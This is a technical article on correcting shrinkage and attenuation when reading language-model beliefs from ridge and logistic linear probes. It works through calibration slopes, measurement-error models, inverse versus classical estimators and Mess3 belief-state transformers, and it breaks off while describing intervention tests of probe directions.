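# Correcting for shrinkage and attenuation when reading model beliefs from regularized linear probes

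## What a linear probe reports and why its outputs bunch around the average

A neural network processes an input in layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers, its activations. Llama-2-7B, a 2023 language model from Meta, produces 4,096 of them per layer for every fragment of text. A linear probe is a regression that predicts a chosen quantity from these activations, such as the height of the mountain a sentence mentions or the probability that the sentence is true. To build one, a researcher runs many inputs through the network, records the activations, pairs each record with a label (the target), and fits the linear formula that best predicts the target, leaving the network unchanged. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) introduced the method for classification as a way to study intermediate layers and reported that a linear boundary separates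 the classes increasingly well in deeper layers.

A regression probe computes z = w·x + c, where x is the list of activations, w is a list of weights of the same length, c is a constant and z is the output. A logistic probe, the usual choice when the target is yes or no, computes the same weighted sum, then uses an S-shaped curve to turn it into a probability. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, treats the two as one method with a different last step. It also explains that high accuracy shows that information about the target is present in the activations. The network may not use that information, which could be left over from earlier processing. Testing whether it does requires an intervention, a deliberate change to the activations.

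Regression outputs bunch around the average of their target almost everywhere, including in fields that have nothing to do with belief. *Debiasing Machine Learning Predictions for Causal Inference Without Additional Ground Truth Data* (Pettersson, Jerzak and Daoud, 2025) explains this bunching in wealth estimates from satellite images. If an image looks like a place with a wealth index of 80, but the training data contain one such place and thousands near 70, the prediction with the smallest expected error lies closer to 70. The same effect can distort a probe's output, z, which people often read as what the model believes. Suppose a probe for mountain heights gives 7,400 metres for Everest, which stands at about 8,850, and 1,500 metres for a hill of 600. Read literally, these outputs mean that the model underrates high mountains and overrates low ones, but the probe could give 7,400 metres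 for Everest even if the model holds the correct figure. Recovering the belief from z requires knowing what caused the bunching.

### From the true value to the output

Reading a model's belief with a linear probe involves four quantities: the true value y, the model's belief b (the estimate of y that it holds and uses), the activations x that carry the belief, and the probe's output z. Each depends on the one before it, and information can be lost at each step.

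Between y and b the loss is ignorance. A model that has met a minor Karakoram peak twice in its training data may do best with a guess near the average for the range. That belief is less extreme than the truth, and it should be. (The model may also be plainly wrong about the peak, which is a different failing and need not pull anything toward the average.)

The researcher reads the activations x at one layer and one position in the text. The model may not have formed the belief b by that point, or may encode it nonlinearly, in a way that no weighted sum of the activations can undo. The activations can also contain information about the true height y that is not reflected in b. A probe trained to predict y will use that information, so its outputs can be more accurate than the belief they are supposed to measure.

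The relationship between x and z depends entirely on the target, the number of examples, and the strength of any weight penalty the researcher uses to fit the probe.

Statisticians would call much of this loss noise. Here that means variation across inputs and across fits, because the same text in the same network gives the same activations, apart from rounding. Some of the variation comes from other content in the text. If the direction in activation space that tracks a mountain's height also tracks its fame, and the probe cannot separate the two, some fame ends up in the height reading. Wording also contributes, since "Everest's summit stands at" and "How tall is Everest?" produce different activations even if the model's belief about Everest is the same.

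The remaining part is error in the weights themselves, because any finite set of examples contains accidental correlations. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) calculate its size in *Pretty Linear Liars*. In n examples, a direction with no real relation to the target will still have a covariance with it of about σ_v σ_f / √n, where σ_v and σ_f are the standard deviations of the activations along that direction and of the target. An unpenalized fit divides this covariance by the variance σ_v², so the accidental weight is about σ_f / (σ_v √n), which grows without limit as the variance along the direction shrinks. These accidental correlations add up across directions, so a regression on 4,096 activations of pure noise would account for about half of the target's variance in 8,000 training examples (4,096/8,000), and for none of it in fresh ones. Meaningful tests therefore use examples that were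 held out of the fit.

The standard measure of noise is reliability, the share of a measurement's variance that comes from the quantity being measured. If the belief contributes a variance of 80 to a reading and noise contributes 20, the reliability is 0.8. Researchers usually estimate it from replicates, which repeat the measurement with a different seed, wording or training sample. This method detects only noise that changes between repeats, so if fame affects every repeat in the same way, its effect will be counted as signal.

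### The ridge penalty

Ordinary least squares chooses the weights that minimize the sum of squared errors. With thousands of correlated activations, those weights are unstable, and with more activations than examples, infinitely many solutions fit the training data perfectly. Ridge regression, which Hoerl and Kennard proposed in 1970, adds a penalty of λ times the sum of the squared weights. *Ridge Regularization* (Hastie, 2020) describes how this biases the weights toward zero but makes them vary less from sample to sample, which improves predictions when λ is well chosen. The penalty normally excludes the constant c, so as the weights shrink, the output moves toward the average of the target rather than toward zero.

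A change of axes makes the effect easy to see. The principal directions of a set of activations are perpendicular directions along which the activations are uncorrelated, ordered from the largest variance to the smallest. In these coordinates the ridge problem falls apart into separate problems with one weight each, and Emneby and colleagues give the solution:

weight = covariance with the target / (variance + λ/n)

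Setting λ to zero gives the unpenalized weight, covariance divided by variance. The share of the unpenalized weight that survives the penalty is therefore

share kept = variance / (variance + λ/n)

Hastie's version of the same fraction is d²/(d² + λ), where d² is n times the variance.

If λ/n is 20, a direction with a variance of 80 keeps 80/100, or 80%, of its weight, and a direction with a variance of 5 keeps 5/25, or 20%. If the unpenalized weights on the two were both 1, the ridge weights are 0.8 and 0.2, and the probe has turned about 31 degrees toward the high-variance direction. Multiplying the output by a constant can restore its spread but not the probe's original direction. The harm from the turn depends on which direction encodes the belief. If the high-variance direction does, the penalty has mostly removed irrelevant signal. If the low-variance direction does, and the other encodes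 something merely correlated with height, such as country, the penalized probe mostly measures country.

Hastie mentions that an unpenalized regression gives nearly the same fit if we copy each training example many times, add random noise of variance λ/n to the activations in every copy and leave the targets unchanged. This explains why shrinkage from a penalty and attenuation from noise look so alike. The share that a direction keeps under the penalty equals the reliability it would have with that much noise added.

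The variances that determine this shrinkage depend partly on the arbitrary scale at which the network stores its activations. Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, prove that if two models give identical outputs for every input, then under mild conditions their final-layer activations differ by an affine change of coordinates (a stretch, rotation or shear, plus a shift). Conversely, dividing the activations along one direction by four and multiplying the network's own reading weights for that direction by four leaves its behaviour unchanged. But this reduces a variance of 80 to 5, so a ridge probe with λ/n = 20 keeps only 20% of the unpenalized weight instead of 80%. An unpenalized probe's weights would rescale to give the same readings as before. Two models with the same beliefs can therefore give differently compressed readings at the same λ, and no test of their behaviour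 would reveal how much of the compression to undo.

Logistic probes usually have the same penalty. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026), which uses one to separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences, minimizes the average prediction loss plus α times the sum of squared weights and tunes α on a development set. Its α corresponds to λ/n because the loss is averaged rather than summed, so a reported penalty is hard to interpret unless the paper states which convention it uses. Hastie notes that when a boundary separates the two classes perfectly, no solution exists without the penalty, because some weights grow without limit and every training example gets a probability of 0 or 1. Perfect separation is normal with thousands of activations and a modest number of examples. Whether such a probe gives 0.7 or 0.99 for a statement therefore depends heavily on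 λ, and only loosely, if at all, on the model's credence (its belief expressed as a probability).

### Two regressions and two slopes

There are two ways to fit a straight line to a probe's outputs and its targets, the values it should measure. Regressing the target on the output gives the calibration slope, which is their covariance divided by the variance of the output. This slope is how far the target is above its mean, on average, when the output is one unit above its own mean. Regressing the output on the target gives the response slope, which is the same covariance divided by the variance of the target. This slope is how much the output changes, on average, when the target increases by one unit.

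Medicine has long used the calibration slope to check risk models. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, put its ideal value at 1. A slope above 1 means the predictions are too moderate, and a slope below 1 means they are too extreme, which is the typical result of overfitting. In one of their examples, a coronary artery disease model built on 5,677 patients had a slope of 0.63 among 4,888 patients in Innsbruck. Relative to the average, its estimates were too high for high-risk patients and too low for low-risk patients.

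Overfitting and the ridge penalty therefore have opposite effects on the calibration slope in held-out data, and a λ chosen to minimize held-out error tends to leave that slope near 1. In a simulation by Hastie with 100 examples and 54 predictors, the unpenalized coefficients were unbiased but highly variable, and the ridge coefficients at a good λ were much closer to the true values. The use of a penalty is not by itself evidence that a probe's outputs are too compressed.

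Even a probe with a perfect calibration slope understates extremes. The proof takes a few lines. The errors of the best unpenalized linear predictor are uncorrelated with its output, since otherwise a change in the weights would reduce them. So the covariance between output and target equals the variance of the output. Divide that by the variance of the output and the calibration slope is exactly 1. Divide it by the variance of the target and the response slope is R², the share of the target's variance that the predictor explains. Lee and Chen (2026), in *Outcome-Calibrated Regression and Predicted Outcome-Based Inference*, derive this and write the average error for cases with target value y as (R² − 1)(y − mean). With an R² of 0.6, mountains 1,000 metres above the average height get outputs 600 metres above it, on average. Yet mountains with outputs 600 metres above average really are 600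 metres above average, taken together. The two statements describe different groups of mountains. (Lee and Chen use the name "calibration slope" for the regression of output on truth, which is the response slope under the definitions above, so it is worth checking which way round a given author has run the regression.)

In the probe with two directions, the penalty changes both slopes. If the target has a variance of 100, of which the two directions explain 85, then without a penalty the calibration slope is 1 and the response slope is 0.85. With λ/n = 20, the calibration slope rises to 1.26 and the response slope falls to 0.65. Multiplying the outputs by 1.26 would bring the calibration slope back to 1 but raise the response slope only to 0.82, short of the original 0.85.

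Every best linear predictor with an R² below 1 produces a plot of output against truth that is flatter than the diagonal, so a flat plot does not by itself show that anything is wrong. Researchers often diagnose excessive regularization from such a plot. Pettersson and colleagues stress that good accuracy does not remove the flattening. The best satellite models in their field have an R² close to 0.80, and a best linear predictor at that level still pulls extreme values a fifth of the way toward the mean.

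### Three sources of compression

So far, we have treated the target as the quantity the reader wants to know. When that quantity is the model's belief, the probe's outputs can bunch around the average because of the penalty, because the activations carry incomplete information, or because the model is uncertain and so its belief is less extreme than the truth. The first two are errors in reading the belief, but a good reading should reflect the model's uncertainty.

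Suppose true heights have a variance of 100 and the model's beliefs are as good as its information allows, with a variance of 60. The response slope of belief on truth is then 0.6. Suppose also that the best linear reading of the activations recovers 90% of the variance in belief, and that the penalty scales this reading by 0.8. The response slope of output on belief is then 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. If the output is related to the truth only through the belief, the response slope of output on truth is 0.72 × 0.6, or about 0.43. For mountains 1,000 metres above average, the model on average believes 600 and the probe gives 430. Correcting the output to 1,000 would match the true heights but overstate the model's belief. The correct figure of 600 can't be calculated from heights and outputs alone, because they determine only the product 0.43, not the separate slopes 0.72 and 0.6.

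One of the probes in *How Much is Left?* (2026) takes the activations at the end of a prompt and predicts how long the model's answer will be. Its outputs should bunch around the average. The model chooses its words partly at random, so the same prompt can lead to a short answer on one run and a long one on another, and the probe estimates a central tendency of the possible lengths. A plot of its outputs against actual lengths would show long answers underpredicted and short ones overpredicted. Stretching the outputs to fit would be a mistake, because at the end of the prompt the network contains no information about how the later random draws will turn out.

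When a probe is trained on true values, the fit also sets the scale of its outputs. If an overconfident model's beliefs all lie twice as far from the average as its information justifies, a regression from its activations to the truth will halve those distances, because that predicts the truth best. The outputs will then look just like those from a well-calibrated model, and the calibration slope against the truth will be 1 in both cases. The slope shows how well the probe's outputs are scaled to predict the truth, but gives no information about the scale of the model's beliefs.

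### Classical and Berkson error

Measurement noise can take two forms, which call for opposite treatment. In classical error, the measurement equals the quantity plus noise that is independent of the quantity. Measurements at each true value average out to that value, a condition that *Generalized measurement error* traces to Pearson and Spearman. Errors from a telescope or a bathroom scale are close to classical. In Berkson error, the quantity equals the prediction plus noise that is independent of the prediction. The standard example is from occupational health, where researchers assign every worker in a group the group's estimated exposure and the workers' real exposures scatter around it. Measurements vary more than the true values under classical error and less under Berkson error, as *Shared and unshared exposure measurement error in occupational cohort studies* points out.

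The difference matters when someone uses the readings in a further analysis, for example to predict a model's choices from its decoded beliefs. *Shared Dosimetry Error in Epidemiological Dose-Response Analyses* explains that, in a linear relation, classical error in the predictor attenuates the slope and Berkson error leaves it unbiased, though both reduce statistical power. When the reading is the outcome instead, Berkson error attenuates the slope and classical error leaves it unbiased. Lee and Chen show that regressing least-squares predictions on another variable gives the true slope multiplied by R², as long as that variable is related to the predictions only through the quantity being predicted.

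| | Classical error | Berkson error |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | measurement = quantity + independent noise | quantity = prediction + independent noise |
| Spread of the readings | wider than the quantity | narrower than the quantity |
| Calibration slope | equal to the reliability | 1 |
| Response slope | 1 | equal to R² |
| Slope when the reading is the predictor | attenuated | unbiased |
| Slope when the reading is the outcome | unbiased | attenuated |

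Machine-learned predictions are usually closer to the right-hand column. *Measuring human capital with social media data and machine learning*, which estimates schooling from Twitter data, finds that predictions are too high for low values and too low for high ones, and classifies this as Berkson-type error. A penalized probe may not fit either column exactly, because both of its slopes can differ from 1, as they did above (1.26 and 0.65).

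The same activations can give a reading with either classical or Berkson error, depending only on how the reading is scaled. In the reading with a reliability of 0.8, the belief has a variance of 80 and independent noise adds 20. This reading has classical error, and its variance of 100 exceeds that of the belief. Multiplying it by 0.8 gives the best linear predictor of the belief, which has a variance of 64 and Berkson error. The rescaled reading contains the same information, but it already gives the right slope when used to predict the model's choices. An analyst who then divides that slope by 0.8, the textbook correction for a reliability of 0.8, makes it a quarter too large.

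## A constructed example in which the belief is known

Researchers can't directly observe a real model's belief, but in a constructed example they know it and can calculate the error of every correction exactly. Suppose a model estimates the percentage of households that own a car in each of many towns. The true percentages y have a mean of 50 and a variance of 100. The model's belief b is the best estimate its evidence allows, with a variance of 64. The remaining variance of 36 comes from facts the model lacks, which are independent of its belief. The model is therefore calibrated, meaning that the towns it estimates at 60 have a true average of 60.

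One activation coordinate, x, equals the belief plus independent noise, both Gaussian. The belief has a variance of 64 and the noise a variance of 16, so x has a variance of 80 and a reliability of 64/80, or 0.8. That meets one of the conventional thresholds for reliability in psychology. Lee (2026), in *How Reliable Are Psychological Measurements?*, calculated reliability for 889 sets of test and questionnaire responses. Of these, 30% fell below 0.8 under a lenient definition, which applies to scores already shrunk toward the mean, and 52% did under a strict one, which applies to unshrunk scores. The two definitions agree when the noise is equally large at every level of the quantity being measured, as it is here.

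The researcher does not know b, so the probe's target is the truth y. The training sample is large enough for accidental correlations to be negligible. Because x and y have only the belief in common, their covariance is 64, and the unpenalized weight is 64/80 = 0.8. With a penalty of λ/n = 20, the weight falls to 64/(80 + 20) = 0.64, and the output is

z = 50 + 0.64 (x − 50)

This output has a variance of 32.8 and a covariance with the truth of 41.0, so its calibration slope is 1.25. Its response slope is 0.64 on the belief and 0.41 on the truth. As with the mountain heights, the slope on the truth is the product of two slopes, 0.64 for belief on truth and 0.64 for output on belief.

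### Three ways to repair the output

In towns where the true figure is 70, the model's belief averages 50 + 0.64 × 20 = 62.8. The noise cancels in the average, so x also averages 62.8, and the ridge output averages 58.2. A researcher who sees 58.2 and knows the true figure is 70 has three obvious ways to stretch the output away from 50.

Multiplying the average reading's distance from 50 by the calibration slope, 1.25, undoes only the effect of the penalty and gives 60.2, the average an unpenalized probe would have produced. Dividing the distance by the response slope on the belief, 0.64, instead gives 62.8, the correct average belief. Dividing it by the response slope on the truth, 0.41, gives 70, which matches the truth but overstates the model's average belief.

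| Reading | Multiple of x's distance from 50 | Variance | Average where the truth is 70 | Mean squared error against the belief | Mean squared error against the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ridge output | 0.64 | 32.8 | 58.2 | 14.8 | 50.8 |
| Penalty undone | 0.80 | 51.2 | 60.2 | 12.8 | 48.8 |
| Divided by 0.64 | 1.00 | 80.0 | 62.8 | 16.0 | 52.0 |
| Divided by 0.41 | 1.56 | 195.3 | 70.0 | 59.3 | 95.3 |

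The stretched reading in the last row is a poor estimate even of the truth. It is barely better than answering 50 for every town, which would have a mean squared error of 64 against the belief and 100 against the truth. The division multiplies the noise along with the signal, so a town with an activation of 70 gets a reading of 81, although the model's belief about such a town is 66 on average.

Unfortunately, this repair also looks best on a plot of the outputs against the true values, and anyone with both can calculate its divisor, but not the 0.64.

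### Why an unbiased reading is less accurate

Dividing by 0.64 gives the right average belief, yet its mean squared error of 16 is worse than the 14.8 of the uncorrected ridge output. Every reading in the table equals 50 plus some multiple k of x's distance from 50, so its error against the belief is (k − 1)(b − 50) plus k times the noise. Squaring and averaging gives

mean squared error = 64 (k − 1)² + 16 k²

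The first term comes from pulling beliefs toward the mean or pushing them away from it, and the second from noise. At k = 1 the first term is zero. The reading is then unbiased at each fixed belief, so towns for which the model's belief is 70 get readings that average 70. But all the noise remains, and the error is 16. At k = 0.8 the first term is 2.6 and the second is 10.2, for a total of 12.8, the lowest error of any multiple.

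The reason is the same as for the satellite estimates of wealth. An activation of 70 could come from a belief of 66 with noise of +4, or from a belief of 74 with noise of −4. The two noise values are equally likely, but beliefs of 66 are about twelve times as common as beliefs of 74. Across all the possibilities, the average belief behind an activation of 70 is 66, which is what the unpenalized probe gives.

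So the right correction depends on how the researcher picked the towns. If the researcher knows only the activation for a single town, 66 is the best reading. For the average of many towns picked because their true figure is 70, the unpenalized 60.2 is too low and 62.8 is right, because averaging cancels the noise but not the pull toward the mean. Comparisons between group averages raise the same issue. If the researcher picks towns by their probe outputs instead, the unpenalized outputs need no further correction.

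### The classical and inverse estimators

Statisticians have argued over the same choice, which they call the calibration problem, since well before neural networks. Here "calibration" means learning to convert an instrument's measurements into the quantity of interest. *A Statistical Perspective on Inverse and Inverse Regression Problems* (2017) gives the example of plutonium, which is extremely hard to measure by direct chemical means. Physicists instead measure the heat or neutrons it emits. They learn how these depend on the amount of plutonium from samples where the amount is known, then have to infer the amount in a new sample from its measurement.

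*A Dynamic Approach to Linear Statistical Calibration* (2014) credits the first solution to Eisenhart (1939), in *The Interpretation of Certain Regression Methods*. This classical estimator regresses the measurement on the known quantity, then solves the fitted equation for the quantity. In 1967 Richard Krutchkoff proposed the inverse estimator, which regresses the quantity directly on the measurement, and reported that its mean squared error in simulations was uniformly smaller than the classical estimator's. The usual way of training a probe is the inverse estimator with many measurements, because it regresses labels on activations.

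With one quantity and one measurement, the two differ by a single factor. Suppose that the quantity has variance τ², that the measurement rises by β for each unit of the quantity, and that independent noise adds a variance of σ². Let d be the distance of a new measurement from its mean. The estimated distance of the quantity from its own mean is then

classical: d / β

inverse: d × βτ² / (β²τ² + σ²)

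Measured from the mean, the inverse estimate is the classical estimate multiplied by β²τ² / (β²τ² + σ²), the reliability of the measurement. If the quantity is the belief, β is 1, so the classical reading of an activation of 70 is 70 and the inverse reading is 50 + 0.8 × (70 − 50) = 66. In a Gaussian model, the inverse estimate is also the average of the quantity given the measurement, so no other estimate, linear or not, has a smaller expected squared error.

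Their errors are related by the same factor, since 12.8 is 0.8 times 16. This fits the results of Centner, Massart and de Jong (1998) in *Inverse calibration predicts better than classical calibration*. They found the inverse method more reliable for predicting chemical concentrations, by proof, by simulation and in two practical examples, and its advantage grew as the measurements became less precise. With a very precise instrument, the reliability is almost 1, so the choice of method hardly matters.

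Probes are imprecise instruments. In *The Prediction Properties of Inverse and Reverse Regression*, Parker, Vining and colleagues compared the two methods for sensors on a NASA research aircraft. (They call the classical method "inverse" and Krutchkoff's "reverse".) One simulation used six calibration points between −1 and 1. When the noise had a standard deviation of 0.01, the two methods gave equally wide 95% prediction intervals. With a standard deviation of 0.5, the intervals at the ends of the range were about 6.5 wide for the classical method and 2.9 for Krutchkoff's, though both methods' intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time. In the car-ownership example, the noise in the activation has half the standard deviation of the belief, so the example is much closer to the noisier case.

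Work by Joseph Berkson and Max Halperin, cited by Parker and colleagues, showed that in large samples the inverse estimator has the smaller error only within an interval around the mean, not uniformly as Krutchkoff had claimed. In the constructed example, at a belief that lies a distance D from 50, the inverse reading has an expected squared error of 0.04D² + 10.2 and the classical reading has 16. The inverse reading therefore has the smaller error when D is less than 12, which covers beliefs between 38 and 62, or about 87% of the towns. In general, the interval extends √(1 + 1/reliability) standard deviations of the quantity on either side of the mean, which is never less than 1.4. So for Gaussian items from the same population as the training set, the inverse estimator has the smaller error for at least 84% of them. It has the larger error for the extreme items, which are often the ones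 that made someone want to correct the probe.

The classical estimator works best when the new items come from a different population than the training items. If a researcher trains the probe on all towns and applies it to suburbs for which the model's beliefs are near 75, the inverse reading pulls each estimate toward 50, the mean for all towns. Its expected squared error at a belief of 75 is 35, against 16 for the classical reading. In many calibration experiments, the experimenter chooses the known values, so their spread doesn't help predict the next sample, and shrinking toward their mean is hard to justify. Krutchkoff himself later concluded that the classical method was better for large samples when extrapolating beyond the calibration data.

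Repeated measurements of the same item also favour the classical method. *On the Choice of Regression in Linear Calibration* (1970), a reply to Krutchkoff, proves that they reduce the inverse method's advantage. If a researcher averages nine readings of one town and still multiplies by 0.8, the noise variance falls to a ninth but the pull toward 50 stays the same. The range in which the inverse reading is more accurate narrows from 38–62 to 46–54. Multiplying by the reliability of the nine-reading average, 0.97, instead of 0.8 corrects this.

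The inverse estimator is best suited to a new item drawn from the same population as the training items. Bruce Hoadley showed in 1970, in Bayesian terms, that it is the best estimate under squared error for a single new measurement if the prior for the unknown quantity is a particular bell-shaped distribution centred on the mean of the calibration values. He also objected that the classical estimate gets full weight even when the data show that the fitted slope is poorly determined. But he did not think his result justified using the inverse estimator everywhere, and he recommended choosing the prior with care.

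The mistake in the last row of the table, dividing by 0.41, is equivalent to using the classical estimator with the truth as the quantity. Regressing x on y gives a slope of 0.64, and inverting that slope multiplies every distance from 50 by 1.56. This corrects for the noise in the activation and the model's ignorance as if both were faults in the instrument. The inverse estimator, by contrast, gets the same weight of 0.8 whether it is trained on the truth or on the belief, because the part of the truth that a calibrated model doesn't know is unrelated to its activations.

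### Matching the variance

Neither estimator gets the spread of beliefs right. The beliefs have a variance of 64, the unpenalized outputs 51.2 and the classical readings 80. This matters for questions about the whole collection, such as how many towns there are for which the model's belief is above 66. Among 10,000 towns, there are about 228. Counting unpenalized outputs gives 127, counting classical readings gives 368, and counting ridge outputs gives 26.

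The shortfall is a general property of good estimates. *Bayesian Decision-theoretic Methods for Parameter Ensembles with Application to Epidemiology* (2011) describes it as the Ghosh–Louis theorem. A set of posterior means (each item's average value given the data) is optimal under squared error, but less spread out than the quantities it estimates. *Empirical and Constrained Empirical Bayes Variance Estimation* (2019) addresses the problem in survey sampling, where direct estimates are too spread out and Bayes estimates are not spread out enough. It adds a constraint that makes the spread of the estimates match that of the quantities being estimated.

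Matching multiplies x's distance from 50 by √0.8, or about 0.894. The readings then have the correct distribution, with a variance of 64 and about 228 towns above 66. Their mean squared error against the belief is 13.5, between the 12.8 of the inverse estimator and the 16 of the classical one. Matching does not remove the bias at each fixed belief, so readings for towns with a true figure of 70 average 61.4, still below the correct 62.8.

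The factor of 0.894 is the geometric mean of the inverse and classical multiples, 0.8 and 1. Leonard (2011), in *Estimating a bivariate linear relationship*, traces this compromise to the economist Ragnar Frisch in 1934. Paul Samuelson later showed that it is the only slope estimate that depends on the data solely through the correlation and the ratio of standard deviations, and that gives the same line whatever the units and whichever variable goes on which axis. Its weakness, Leonard points out, is that it uses the relationship between the two variables only to determine the sign of the slope. A column of random numbers can therefore be rescaled to a variance of 64 as easily as a good probe's output can, and its histogram would look just as convincing.

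Matching the variance also requires the right target. A researcher who has only the true values may stretch the readings to a variance of 100, because that is the true variance across towns. The error against the belief then rises to 20.9, and the researcher again credits the model with distinctions it can't make.

### Two models behind the same data

All of these calculations relied on x being a noisy reading of a calibrated belief. Suppose instead that x contains no noise and is the belief itself. The beliefs then have a variance of 80, and the slope of truth on belief is 64/80 = 0.8, so the model is overconfident. The towns it puts at 70 average 66.

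In both cases, x and y have the same means, variances and covariance, which fully determine a Gaussian distribution. Even data from a million towns would not distinguish the two models, and neither would a probe, because its training data and therefore its weights are the same in both cases. But for an activation of 70, the best reading of the belief is 66 in the first case and 70 in the second. In the second case, the unpenalized probe has a mean squared error of 3.2 against the belief, and the classical reading has no error.

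There are many more possibilities than these two. For example, if the noise has a variance of 30, the belief has a variance of 50 and the slope of truth on belief is 64/50 = 1.28, so the model is underconfident. Leonard attributes the general result to Olav Reiersøl, who showed in 1950 that a straight-line relationship between two noisily measured Gaussian quantities has six unknown parameters, but the data provide only five numbers for estimating them. In the example, the unknowns are the mean and variance of the belief, the variance of the noise, the intercept and slope relating truth to belief, and the variance in the truth that the belief leaves unexplained. The five numbers are two means, two variances and a covariance.

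The data still put bounds on the true slope. The textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) sets the proof as an exercise: if the errors are independent of each other and of the true quantities, the true slope is at least as steep as the slope from regressing y on x and at most as steep as the reciprocal of the slope from regressing x on y. Frisch published these bounds in 1934, and *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) describes them as perhaps the first well-known result in what economists now call partial identification, the study of what data can establish when they cannot determine a single answer. In the example, the bounds are 0.8 and 1/0.64, or 1.56. The slope is at the lower bound if x has no noise. It is at the upper bound if the noise has a variance of 39 and the belief is an exact linear function of the truth, so that the model's only error is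 to systematically understate how far each figure is from 50. For an activation of 70, the best reading of the belief from x alone can therefore lie anywhere from 60.2 to 70.

Group averages are safer than readings for single towns. Noise that is independent of the truth adds nothing to the covariance between x and y, so the average belief for towns with a true figure of 70 is 62.8 in all of these models. The data do not determine the reliability, so they do not determine the reading for a single town or the spread of the beliefs either.

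The exact tie is specific to Gaussian data. *Identification of Linear Regressions with Errors in all Variables* (2014) proves that the slopes can be recovered when the hidden quantities are not jointly normal and are independent of the errors. Beliefs that cluster in two groups, for example, would affect the shape of the data's distribution in ways that Gaussian noise could not. But this method relies entirely on the finer details of the distributions, so a small dependence between noise and belief could distort its estimates.

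One way to settle the matter is to assume that the model is calibrated. The slope of truth on belief must then be 1, which requires a noise variance of 16, and the unpenalized probe gives the best reading. But this assumption can't be used to test whether the model is overconfident, because it already rules out overconfidence.

The other way is to obtain a second activation for each town, with the same belief but fresh noise. The covariance between the two readings equals the variance of the belief. The calibrated model is right if the covariance is 64 (a correlation of 0.8), and the overconfident model is right if it is 80 (a correlation of 1). The noise in the two readings must be independent, which is the main difficulty in estimating reliability from repeated seeds and prompts.

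Replicates answer the question here only because x is on the same scale as the belief. Activations in a real network have arbitrary units, as Lee and Kondor's result on rescaling implies. Suppose that x moves 1.25 units for each unit of belief and has no noise. Two readings of x would correlate perfectly, as they do for the overconfident model, but the belief would be calibrated and the unpenalized output would equal it. Telling these cases apart requires evidence about the size of the belief, such as the figures the model gives when asked or how much its answers change when a researcher changes x.

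## Small transformers whose correct beliefs can be computed

The car-ownership example stipulated the belief, but a real network's belief is not given. Researchers can train a network on artificial text generated by a random process they designed. They can then calculate what an ideal reader of the text would believe at every point, and how that reader's predictions would change if the belief changed. The network's own belief is still unknown and may differ from the ideal reader's.

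### The Mess3 process

Much of this work uses Mess3, a hidden Markov model with three states. A hidden Markov model moves at random between states that an observer can't see, and emits a visible symbol at each step. In the usual version, Mess3 stays in its current state with probability 0.9 and moves to each of the other two with probability 0.05. It then emits A, B or C. Each state emits one of these symbols with probability 0.85 and each of the other two with probability 0.075.

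An observer who knows these numbers can keep a running probability for each state. Let η be the current list of three probabilities, and let T(x) be the matrix whose entries give the chance of moving from one state to another while emitting the symbol x. After seeing x, the new list is

η′ = ηT(x) / (sum of the entries of ηT(x))

Before the first symbol, the probabilities of the three states are (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). An A changes them to (0.85, 0.075, 0.075), and a second A changes them to (0.975, 0.013, 0.013). If a B follows, they become (0.54, 0.42, 0.04), because the B could be a stray symbol from the first state or the first symbol after a move to the second. Each set of probabilities is a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty, and the possible points form a fractal. None of them reaches a corner, since even an endless run of A's raises the first probability only to about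 0.989.

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, trained a small transformer to predict the next symbol of Mess3 sequences. It had four layers and 64 activations per position, and its training data did not include the states. They then fitted an unpenalized regression from the last layer's activations to the ideal beliefs, and the outputs reproduced the fractal with a mean squared error of 0.0004. The error was 0.0003 when they used the activations after the final LayerNorm, which standardizes them just before the network computes its prediction. The fit was about as good on held-out inputs. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the regression put every input at the centre of the triangle. This is complete shrinkage, as expected when the activations contain no information about the target.

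### What a close fit leaves open

Shai and colleagues noted that they had not tested whether the network uses these representations to update beliefs. A high R² is also weak evidence that a network has learned to represent the belief. In *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, Abdullah X (2026) trained transformers on four-state processes and decoded the ideal beliefs with ridge probes. The held-out R² was 0.93 when the symbols were informative about the state, and fell to 0.85 and 0.78 as they became less informative. But probes on untrained transformers with random weights did about as well, and so did a regression on the last four symbols. This is probably because the ideal belief depends mostly on recent symbols, which random weights still pass on, and a regression can reconstruct the belief from them. For Mess3, there is some evidence that training matters, since Shai and colleagues' probe error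 fell steadily during training.

Farrugia-Roberts (2026), in *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling*, followed that decline much further. In 16 Mess3 transformers trained ten times longer than the original, the probe error kept falling. In one network trained for 100 million steps, however, the error fell, rose again and then began to level off. A transformer of finite size can't compute the ideal belief exactly, so Farrugia-Roberts suggests that the network converges on a nearby representation that it can compute, passing close to the ideal on the way. If so, the ideal belief differs slightly from the network's own belief, and more training won't remove the difference.

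In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) found a different fractal halfway through a one-layer Mess3 transformer. At that point, attention has added up a separate correction for each earlier symbol, whereas the ideal update multiplies probabilities and renormalizes them. With the settings above, their formula for this sum gives the first state a value of 1.29 after two A's. A value outside 0 to 1 therefore isn't always a probe error, because an intermediate layer may hold something that isn't yet a probability.

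Other studies have looked for the same geometry in richer settings. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (*Transformers learn factored representations*, 2026) ran five hidden processes at once, three of them Mess3, and found that the network represented its belief about each process in its own set of directions, nearly perpendicular to the others. Levinson (*Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, 2026) searched Google's Gemma-2-9B for the same kind of triangle and its higher-dimensional relatives, and found 13 candidates. A few passed a further test, and Levinson calls the evidence preliminary.

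### Probes that decode and probes that steer

Emneby and colleagues asked whether the original Mess3 network uses the directions that a probe finds. They ran all 9,840 possible sequences of one to eight symbols through the network and recorded the activations at the final LayerNorm. They weighted each sequence by its probability, so the data contained no sampling error. They then fitted an unpenalized probe and a series of ridge probes with increasing λ.

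To test a probe, they chose a new belief and made the smallest change to the activations that made the probe output it. They then compared the network's next-symbol probabilities with those the new belief implies. The intervention loss is the squared difference between the two, averaged over 496 target beliefs from three starting points. The probe loss is the mean squared error of the decoded beliefs.

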